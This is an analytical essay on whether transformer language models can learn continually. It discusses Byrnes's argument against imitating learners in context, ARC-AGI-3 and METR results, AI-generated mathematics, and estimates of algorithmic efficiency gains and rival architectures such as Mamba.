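They also object to training models to think in human language. An agent that had learned to reason from people who lived a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and would have needed experiments to discover the mistake. They expect a system that learns from experience to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language.

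RLVR is partly this kind of learning, since its rewards don't depend on a rater's opinion, but its episodes are short and its tasks come from a prepared list. Silver and Sutton would bring back older reinforcement learning tools that LLM developers mostly dropped. These include value functions, which estimate future reward so that an agent can judge a step before the final result is known, and models of how the world responds to the agent's actions.

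This is a strong case for learning by doing, but less clearly a case for LLMs. Silver and Sutton think today's technology is a good enough foundation "with appropriately chosen algorithms", and a transformer could run everything they describe. But real outcomes arrive slowly. An agent that gets its reward from a monthly sales figure receives twelve rewards a year, while a coding agent can make thousands of attempts in a day. Silver and Sutton mention that this delay could slow AI self-improvement. Current reinforcement learning needs so many attempts that an agent with twelve rewards a year would probably need a much more sample-efficient algorithm, and that algorithm could be a new paradigm.

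### Imitating a learner with fixed weights

Some people think in-context learning could be enough, given longer inputs and better notes. Steven Byrnes argued against this view in 2026 with the slogan "You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn."

Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean what AlphaZero does over a million games, or what a person does over a 20-year career. The learner keeps changing its own weights (or synapses), and each change builds on earlier ones. It can go from knowing nothing to being an expert, and can discover things nobody has shown it. He thinks people who work on LLMs often treat continual learning as a problem of losing track of information. But he says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the 35-year-old expert she might become.

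His argument uses a deep Q network, a type of system DeepMind introduced in 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error. Suppose one plays Breakout a million times, starting with random moves and gradually improving, while a transformer learns to predict its moves. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. The transformer may well play as the Q network did at some stage of its training. But would it keep improving over the next ten million moves, until it used strategies it had never seen the Q network use?

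Byrnes says it would not. The deep Q network improves because a program changes its weights millions of times. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input, while its own weights stay fixed. Solomonoff induction could do this because the programs it considers include the deep Q network together with its training code, but a transformer is limited to the functions a transformer can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm would know after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps.

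He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight updates, as von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022. One commenter estimated that the number of gradient descent steps a transformer can imitate in one pass through its layers grows only with the number of layers, so a model with 100 layers might imitate about 100 steps.

Researchers in a small field claim to have done what Byrnes calls impossible. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on recordings of reinforcement learning agents as they improved, and reported that the transformers then improved in context too. Byrnes suspects that the transformers just picked up the strategies the agents eventually found. Someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game may then need only two, but this doesn't show that he has learned how to learn. For a better test, Byrnes proposes ending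 the recording well before the agent reaches its best play and seeing whether the transformer gets better than anything in the recording. A commenter offered a later paper as a counterexample, but conceded after rereading one of its graphs that it didn't show a transformer doing this.

Another commenter did get a positive result on a toy problem. He trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training covered only 50 steps, and the network kept learning usefully up to step 100. But that strategy only requires tracking how often each machine has been tried and what it has paid, so the result gives little evidence about whether a network could imitate a learner with millions of weights.

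### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes often illustrates his view with an experiment that nobody has run. A developer removes linear algebra from the training data, along with everything that depends on it, and trains an LLM on what remains. The developer then gives the LLM several linear algebra textbooks as input. Could the LLM answer hard questions that the books don't answer and develop the subject further?

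Byrnes strongly predicts that such learning could not take transformers to superintelligence. His example is an LLM trying to learn linear algebra from a textbook. The subject has many connected concepts, such as matrices, bases, determinants and eigenvectors, and a typical sentence in the book relates one to another. A reader who knows neither concept gets nothing from the sentence. A human student would also be lost at first, but her brain changes as she works, and after a few weeks she can read chapter 5 because she has absorbed chapters 1 to 4. The LLM's weights don't change as it reads.

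The technical part of the argument concerns the forward pass, which is one run through all the layers and produces one token. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed for the current word and earlier words, but never what higher layers have computed. For example, layer 4 at word 72 has no access to what layer 7 computed at word 12. So however long the textbook is, reading it can't involve a chain of more steps than the model has layers. Suppose the model has 100 layers and needs ten of them to form a new concept from concepts it already has. It could then form a chain of at most ten concepts, each building on the last, such as vectors, matrices and matrix products. Forming all ten would leave no layers for answering the question.

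One commenter replied that the LLM can get around this limit by writing. Each token it generates goes back in at the first layer, so later passes can build on what the top layer computed. In a model with 100 layers, a thousand generated tokens allow a chain of up to 100,000 steps, which is the main reason reasoning models write so much before they answer. The model could write its own explanation of a matrix as a rule that moves every point in space. Its lower layers would process that text once and keep the result in the KV cache, where later passes could look it up. On this view, the cache partly substitutes for updating the weights.

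Byrnes answered that the model's own notes are just more textbook material. He said the books probably contain the same explanation of a matrix, and it didn't help there. The model has to make sense of the books and notes together in every new pass, with the same number of layers and with weights that were never trained on matrices. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass, and if no such text exists, the model can't write it. He thinks even the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing the matrix wouldn't help.

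The commenter is right that a transformer that writes has no fixed limit on the number of steps it can take in sequence. The rest of Byrnes's argument is about how much understanding can pass through text, which mathematics can't settle. Text is certainly a narrow channel. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, each token carries at most 18 bits from one pass to the next, while the top layer computes thousands of numbers. But the model may not need to work with the whole subject in one pass to write a useful next token. For example, written instructions are enough for checking whether a vector is an eigenvector, which takes only multiplying it by the matrix and seeing whether the result is a multiple of the original. Byrnes would call this following a procedure without understanding it, and doubts that it would be enough to develop the subject.

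The commenter agrees that current LLMs would fail the test, but thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its lower layers, and to notice when one isn't working and try another. He also doubts that AI research needs learning this deep, because the concepts used in the research are already in the training data.

Developers could also let a model pass more information from one step to the next. Some researchers have experimented with feeding a model's internal activations back into its first layer instead of a token. Such a model would still be a transformer in the broad sense. Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its running summary could in principle imitate a learner with a billion weights, but he doesn't believe that training would ever find this solution, or that it would run without wasting an enormous amount of compute.

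### Systems that do change their weights

As Byrnes acknowledges, the argument about imitation doesn't apply to a system that updates its weights as it works. If an LLM learns something in context and a program then trains the LLM on it, the learning comes from that program. He counts a model that repeatedly distills its own work into its weights as a true continual learner, whether or not it works well.

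Such a model could also get through the textbooks, which a fixed one might not. It would read chapter 1 and do exercises until the idea of a matrix was in its weights before going on to chapter 2. Each chapter would have to introduce few enough new concepts for the model to follow in context. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with self-distillation show that a single step of this kind can work, at least for new facts and skills. They didn't test whether dozens of steps can build on each other.

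Doc-to-LoRA is a less clear case. It changes the weights, but it computes the change by running a fixed network over the document once, so the limit on serial steps could apply to how it reads the document. Byrnes doesn't count it as continual learning in his sense.

He also thinks that LLMs in a closed loop, with no human help, can't invent useful new concepts and train themselves to use them. He mostly didn't defend this claim, and when a commenter pointed to a recent success in automated mathematics, he said that time would tell. But he noted that the success depended on a proof checker, whereas people developed mathematics for thousands of years without one.

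So the argument gives good reason to doubt that longer inputs and better notes will be enough on their own, but not that transformers can learn through weight updates. Researchers disagree about how hard the second approach will be. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and that Ilya Sutskever agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same year that the problem may be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts more modestly that models' use of memory files and long inputs will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. That could easily happen without proving Byrnes wrong, because he is talking about much deeper learning.

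### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most tests to measuring what is in dispute. A system has to play simple turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Its weights don't change during a game, so whatever it learns has to stay in its input.

| Model (2026) | What it keeps between actions | Games | Score |
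|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at the launch in March | Its moves and visible notes | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Its moves and visible notes | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Its full reasoning, with summaries of older parts | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Its moves and visible notes | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Its full reasoning, with summaries of older parts | Semi-private | 99.9% |

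The middle rows come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard test program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The program also dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long. Changing these two settings nearly tripled the model's score without changing its weights, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games.

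Better memory therefore explains part of the progress, so comparisons have to hold memory constant. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard program. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, still a very large improvement on 0.50% in about six months.

In the standard version of the test, Astra has to fit almost everything it has learned about a game into notes it writes for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where the objects were, how they moved and which actions to take in what order. It read and used this notation correctly in later passes. When it could keep its full reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average.

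This is good evidence against the view that LLMs can only repeat what they have seen, but weaker evidence against Byrnes's view. ARC Prize's human testers tried about nine games each in 90-minute sessions, so a game takes a person roughly ten minutes. Byrnes has always accepted that an LLM might match what people can learn in about a minute, and his prediction is about what people learn in years. The games also follow fixed rules and rely only on basic ideas such as objects and movement. ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

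The improvement from March to September also came from training new models, so it is partly an example of the slowest kind of learning by doing.

### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be (by the time a skilled person needs for it) before a model fails half the time. Its January 2026 report *Time Horizon 1.1* gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. In May it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. (A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the earlier number is probably a little high.)

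Byrnes doesn't think these results show that LLMs learn on the job, the way a person would over two days in an unfamiliar codebase. He estimates that an LLM has read at least two billion lines of code, which would take a person about 100 years without sleep. He argues that someone with that much experience could do an eight-hour programming task by combining things they already knew. METR's measure can't show whether the models did this or learned on the job, because it doesn't record how much of a task was new to them.

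Longer tasks would help show whether Byrnes or his opponents are right. If LLMs depend on what they knew beforehand, their success should drop on projects that take months and involve many new, connected ideas. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Byrnes and his opponents expect different results only on much longer ones.

### Mathematics that nobody had done

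Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because no human solution exists to imitate. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of these results came from a single prompt, and that each solution took about three hours' worth of compute on average.

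Many of the manuscripts remain unverified. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, the usual language for such checks. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day or so because of a sign error and revised another 14. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but said some unchecked proofs may contain serious errors.

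A paper can be in doubt even when it comes with a formal proof. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who found that the formal proof, written in Lean code, doesn't match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, but a different one.

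The checked results support one part of the case for transformers, that a model can go beyond its human examples where a reliable check exists, and sometimes against expert opinion. Later in October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that the company had a Lean version a day after the proof, though outside experts still have to review it. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within a year. OpenAI hasn't named the model behind the manuscripts, so we can only infer that it is a transformer and that RLVR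 made it so strong.

The important question for Byrnes's argument is whether any of the manuscripts contains a new concept. He claims that LLMs use existing concepts very well but are bad at inventing new ones. Such a system could still solve hundreds of open problems if the solutions only needed known techniques that nobody had combined. Some evidence suggests that this happened here. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medalists warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding.

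There is also evidence for the opposite view. Several mathematicians thought that some of the questions in the October manuscripts were too specific, or too contrary to expert belief, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when reporters asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find good questions, which is closer to inventing concepts than answering other people's questions. Many of the papers are also more than 100 pages long. Proofs of that length usually define new objects and prove a series of results about them, so the model must have correctly used definitions that weren't in its training data. This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's claim that LLMs fail when their input contains many new and connected concepts, unless the definitions are small variations on familiar ones.

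Nobody can yet say which it is. OpenAI has published the model's reasoning for only ten of the problems, and some of the manuscripts are so badly written that specialists can't follow them. It also takes time to recognize an important concept. Mathematicians value the matrix because people in many fields went on to use it, and the manuscripts are too recent for that to have happened. The manuscripts also don't show learning over time, because the model seems to have attacked most of the problems separately, without using one result to reach the next.

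### LeCun's and Marcus's objections

Yann LeCun's doubts concern what LLMs learn from and how they produce answers. One of his best-known arguments, from talks in 2023, is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Current models have written 100-page proofs that pass a computer check, so something in this calculation is wrong for them. The mistake is most likely the assumption that errors are irreversible, since reasoning models often notice their errors and go back.

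LeCun's other argument has held up better. He thinks that intelligence depends on a model of the physical world, which text describes in little detail, and that AI should learn this model from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract representation of what happens next. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor mathematics tests this argument. It is an objection to language models more than to transformers, since the video models that his group built at Meta on this principle used transformer layers.

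Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't generalize reliably beyond their training data. In an early experiment, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When given an odd number, it still ended its answer with a 0, because it had never learned to produce a 1 in that position. A person would have seen at once that the rule was to copy. Marcus concludes that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as networks. In September 2026, he disputed that Astra is a general intelligence.

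LLMs have seen so much data that failures as simple as this are rare, but the objection still applies to tasks unlike anything in the training data. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 counts against the strongest version of the objection, because those games were designed to be unfamiliar. It also supports Marcus in one respect, because Astra did well by writing rules in symbols. When ARC Prize tested it in a setup that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of guards. A transformer that writes and runs programs combines a network with symbols, although Marcus had expected people to build the symbolic part.

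### A better algorithm inside the transformer

A transformer might also acquire a better learning algorithm during its own training, without anyone looking for one. In-context learning arose this way, when networks trained to predict text turned out to be able to learn from examples in their input. One commenter on Byrnes's work suggests that the simple core of intelligence could emerge the same way in a much larger LLM after a lot of reinforcement learning. He argues that evolution found this algorithm without understanding it, and that an LLM trained by reinforcement learning is already better at finding algorithms than any earlier program. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to discover better ways of thinking from experience.

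Byrnes replies that people have designed every large-scale learning algorithm, from the first neural networks to the transformer, through ordinary research, and that automatic search has only chosen a few settings. He says even the ambitious searches in the literature explore spaces of about 100 bits, while a program as short as *microgpt* takes up thousands of bits.

That comparison underrates gradient descent a little, since it doesn't try out programs one by one and did find in-context learning. Training would also have to favour the better algorithm. On short tasks, a model does well by relying on what it already knows and gains little from learning faster. Another commenter pointed out that longer tasks change this, because the model has to learn more within each attempt. Developers are already moving towards longer tasks for commercial reasons. Byrnes's test with the unfinished recordings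 would be one way to check whether a real learning algorithm has emerged, since a model with one should overtake its teacher.

If this happened, the first superintelligence could be a transformer whose abilities came from an algorithm that nobody had designed. It would also waste computation, because every step of that algorithm would have to pass through the transformer's layers. A researcher who managed to work out the algorithm from the weights could write it as a separate program and run it with far less computation.

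## How large gains in algorithmic efficiency have come about

Since 2012, researchers have greatly reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of skill. The evidence suggests that most of this reduction came from a few large discoveries, which makes another one easier to imagine. If it had come from hundreds of small improvements, there would be little reason to expect a single discovery to beat today's transformer by a wide margin. However, the largest discovery by far is the transformer itself, and most of its estimated advantage is extrapolated from very small networks.

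### A halving every eight months

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They recorded the size, amount of training data and prediction error on standard texts for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted the Chinchilla scaling law, modified so that each parameter and training token counts for more every year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

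Halving the compute requirement every eight months improves efficiency by a factor of about 2.8 a year. From 2014 to 2023 that compounds to about 22,000, the figure people usually quote. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. They didn't observe a gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their data, and they couldn't have expected to, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything like modern compute. They estimate that the transformer contributed a factor of about 7 (the interval runs from 3 to 46). That is a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, so most of the progress would have come from other improvements.

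The method can't identify those improvements. It also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. But the developers with the most compute may also have had the best algorithms, and it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the other in a statistical fit. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, accepted that the criticism could be devastating.

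### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain through experiments called ablations. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same prediction error.

No single part made much difference. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it. A better optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Changing the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training made a difference of less than 5%.

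When Gundlach and colleagues changed four parts of the transformer back to something like the 2017 design at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, much less than the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate results. Researchers choose the parts of a transformer to work well with one another, so changing only one does extra damage, which Gundlach and colleagues compare to how a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Multiplying published gains will therefore overestimate total progress.

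Replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer made training 7.9 times more efficient at this scale. Multiplying this by estimates from other studies for expert layers (2), better datasets (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) gives a total gain of about 76, which is 290 times too small to explain the gain of 22,000.

A separate group found a similar result with a larger network, a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Layer normalization, the newer position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing attention) together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. The group estimated the transformer's own gain at 10- to 50-fold, but only at large scale.

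### Two gains that grow with scale

The missing factor could come from improvements whose gain grows with compute. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text, and the transformers had the steeper scaling curve. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, the ratio would be about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023. A transformer with older versions of its parts had almost the same slope as the modern one, so the newer parts don't seem to become more valuable with scale.

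The second improvement was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020 favoured model size too heavily, and DeepMind's Chinchilla work corrected it in 2022. With 10<sup>23</sup> operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens of text, while the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, better allocation improves efficiency by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10<sup>20</sup> operations, 3.7 at their 2023 compute level of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and about 7 at 10<sup>23</sup>.

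They estimate the total gain from 2012 to 2023 as

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

where the last factor covers expert layers and all the small changes. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of this, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. The remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data, many minor improvements or errors in either estimate. (An earlier version of the paper, from November 2025, extrapolated to a larger amount of compute and arrived at a total above 20,000. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes that version and gives the share of the two changes as 91%.)

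If this account is right, most of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was one discovery that became more valuable as models were trained with more computation. A laboratory that had kept training small models would have seen little of the gain. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations per model, the decade's algorithmic progress might have improved efficiency by a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 that Gundlach and colleagues allow for hardware over ten years.

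Chinchilla corrected a mistake about how to use an existing algorithm, so the transformer is the only new learning algorithm on the list. It drew on several earlier ideas. Attention had been used for translation since 2014, the shortcut connections that carry information past each layer came from image recognition in 2015, and layer normalization dates from 2016. "Attention Is All You Need" combined these and removed the recurrence. An automated search that tested each idea separately inside an LSTM would have found modest gains, but might have missed how well the parts work together without recurrence.

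### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

These results rest on small experiments. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, a data-center GPU from 2017, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves by a factor of about 100,000 to reach the compute levels of 2023. If the curves still matched the experiments at 10<sup>16</sup> operations but the difference between their slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 could become 485 or 35,860. In every version they tried, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

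The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Developers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Similarly, researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimizer, far inferior for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it nearly as good. The LSTM's error signals also reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer learned from passages of 128. But 128 tokens is very short, and transformers usually do best with long texts, so a test with longer passages might have increased their lead.

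The gain from expert layers may also be larger than a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies, one that estimates a factor of 7 at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and another that estimates a factor of 20 at only 10<sup>20</sup>. The estimates disagree, but in both the gain grows with compute. If either is roughly right, expert layers are another large improvement, and this one kept the transformer. RLVR may be a further case. Forethought thinks it probably works better at larger scale, but nobody has measured how its gain changes with compute.

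The record suggests that large gains come from a few changes, but it doesn't show that such gains require abandoning the current paradigm. In just over a decade, one architecture has clearly replaced another only once, and a single case can't establish how often this happens.

### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100 GPUs, at a cost of $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which at first seems to confirm Ho and colleagues' estimate.

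Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that several unrelated kinds of progress happen to multiply to this number:

| Cause | Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | About 30% more operations per dollar each year |
| Learning algorithm | 5 | Changes to the network, the optimizer and their settings |
| Optimization | 2.5 | Code that makes better use of a particular chip |
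| Better data | 8 | Carefully selected educational text in place of pages linked from Reddit |
| Total | 600 | |

This split is Byrnes's guess. He chose round factors that multiply to 600, says he hasn't checked them in detail, and has never trained an LLM. But only the factor of 5 is relevant here, and over seven years it works out to about 26% a year, or a doubling of efficiency every three years. More generally, Byrnes estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 have contributed at most a factor of ten or so, not counting the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

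Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested part of this split. They trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Patel and Han tested each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With 10<sup>19</sup> operations, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

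That supports Byrnes's view that data mattered more than the learning algorithm. It also suggests that his factors overlap. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the data together, the gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Byrnes's factors for the algorithm and data multiply to 40. If the lower result also holds for *nanochat*, hardware and optimization must account for more than he assumed. It may not hold exactly, because *nanochat* uses newer tricks and Byrnes compared scores on a different set of tests.

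Patel and Han think the main benefit of work on models was to make very large training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment with small models can't measure that benefit, so they don't conclude that the work was unimportant. They also suspect that data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text without losing much.

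A dispute in the comments on Byrnes's post shows how hard it is to separate the effects of algorithms from those of data. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, scored as well on the benchmark HellaSwag as two families of open models from 2023 that used about ten times as much compute. A commenter saw this as evidence that DeepMind had much better algorithms. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's dataset contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either could be the reason, and nobody can rerun the comparison with the same text because DeepMind hasn't released Gopher's training data.

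*Most algorithmic progress is data progress* discusses an essay by Beren Millidge that argues more broadly for the importance of data. Separating better data from better algorithms matters a lot when judging whether researchers could find a successor to the transformer. A cleaner dataset would help almost any network that learns from text, so it shouldn't count as evidence that researchers keep finding better learning algorithms.

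### Why other estimates are so much higher

Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress improves efficiency about 4-fold a year. He wrote that companies regularly find 1.2-fold improvements, sometimes 2-fold ones, and very occasionally 10-fold ones. He counted ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware among these improvements.

Seven years at that rate would give a gain of about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds impossible to reconcile with the known changes. He suspects that some of this gain counts growth in compute twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful arithmetic 60% of the time, but the share drops to 40% when the company buys many more chips and the connections between them become a bottleneck. If its engineers then write better code that brings the share back to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But the code only gives the company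 the full benefit of the chips it bought, so multiplying that gain by the growth in compute counts the same progress twice. A commenter collected published figures that fit this account, in which the share was about 30% for one system in 2019 and 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

Other commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate rather than the average since 2018. He can also see unpublished algorithms, which no outside estimate includes. So his figure could be right for the best private methods, but outsiders cannot check it or tell how much of it comes from the learning algorithm.

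Ho now guesses that training becomes about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate, from his article for Epoch AI, includes gains from better data and from the training that follows pretraining, which his 2024 estimate largely left out or couldn't separate. He is uneasy with it because that rate would make DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, even though the two designs aren't very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains explain most of this, but isn't sure the numbers add up. Capabilities also improved a good deal in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale dependence alone.

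The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. Unlike the other estimates, it measures how quickly later developers can reproduce an existing level of ability with less compute. The paper takes a score on an index of ten benchmarks, identifies the first model to reach it, and then tracks the least compute that any later model needed to do the same. By this measure, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how one averages the results for different scores. The yearly factors for individual scores range from about 2 to about 30,000, so the average depends heavily on a few models.

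Catching up is easier than being first, partly because of distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities by imitating it, and took about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Commenters on MIRI's estimate added that later models may score well because developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use.

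| Estimate | What it counts | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | Public training recipes, at 10<sup>19</sup> operations | 1.24 |
| Byrnes, since 2018 | Changes to the learning algorithm after the transformer | about 1.3 |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | Public recipes and datasets together | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Changes to the algorithm, including gains that come from scaling up | about 2.1 |
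| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | All improvements in pretraining, with data and algorithms mixed | about 2.8 |
| Amodei, 2025 | Improvements inside leading companies, including use of hardware | about 4 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, including data and post-training | about 10 |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Reproducing an ability that another model already has | 16 to 60 |

The estimates disagree mostly because they include different things. The two that come closest to isolating gains from the learning algorithm since 2018 are the lowest of the single-cause estimates, at 24% and about 30% a year. Neither is evidence that a large part of the transformer's design was badly wrong and that people have been fixing it since.

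### The transformer's challengers

If a far better architecture for predicting text were easy to find, one of the transformer's many competitors would probably have shown a clear advantage by now. Most are designed to avoid the growing amount of computation that attention requires as texts get longer.

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, returns to the recurrent approach of keeping a running summary of fixed size. At each token, the network computes from the token how much of the old summary to keep and how much to add. A filler word might leave the summary almost unchanged, while a name might replace part of it. An LSTM also does this, but it has to process tokens one at a time. Mamba's updates have a simpler mathematical form that lets a GPU combine many of them in parallel. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its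 size.

Larger tests reduced that advantage. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at Nvidia trained Mamba models and a transformer with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens of the same text. The pure Mamba models did as well as the transformer on many tasks, but worse at copying from the input or finding one entry in a list such as a phone book. Mamba's fixed-size summary of the input can't hold every number in a long list, whereas attention has direct access to the whole input. A hybrid in which about 7% of the layers used attention beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 standard tests.

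RWKV is another recurrent design. Its seventh version, from 2025, came close to the best open transformers of about 3 billion parameters on English tests, despite training on less text than many of them. This is encouraging, but the models learned from different data, and Patel and Han's experiment shows that differences in data can easily outweigh differences in the model.

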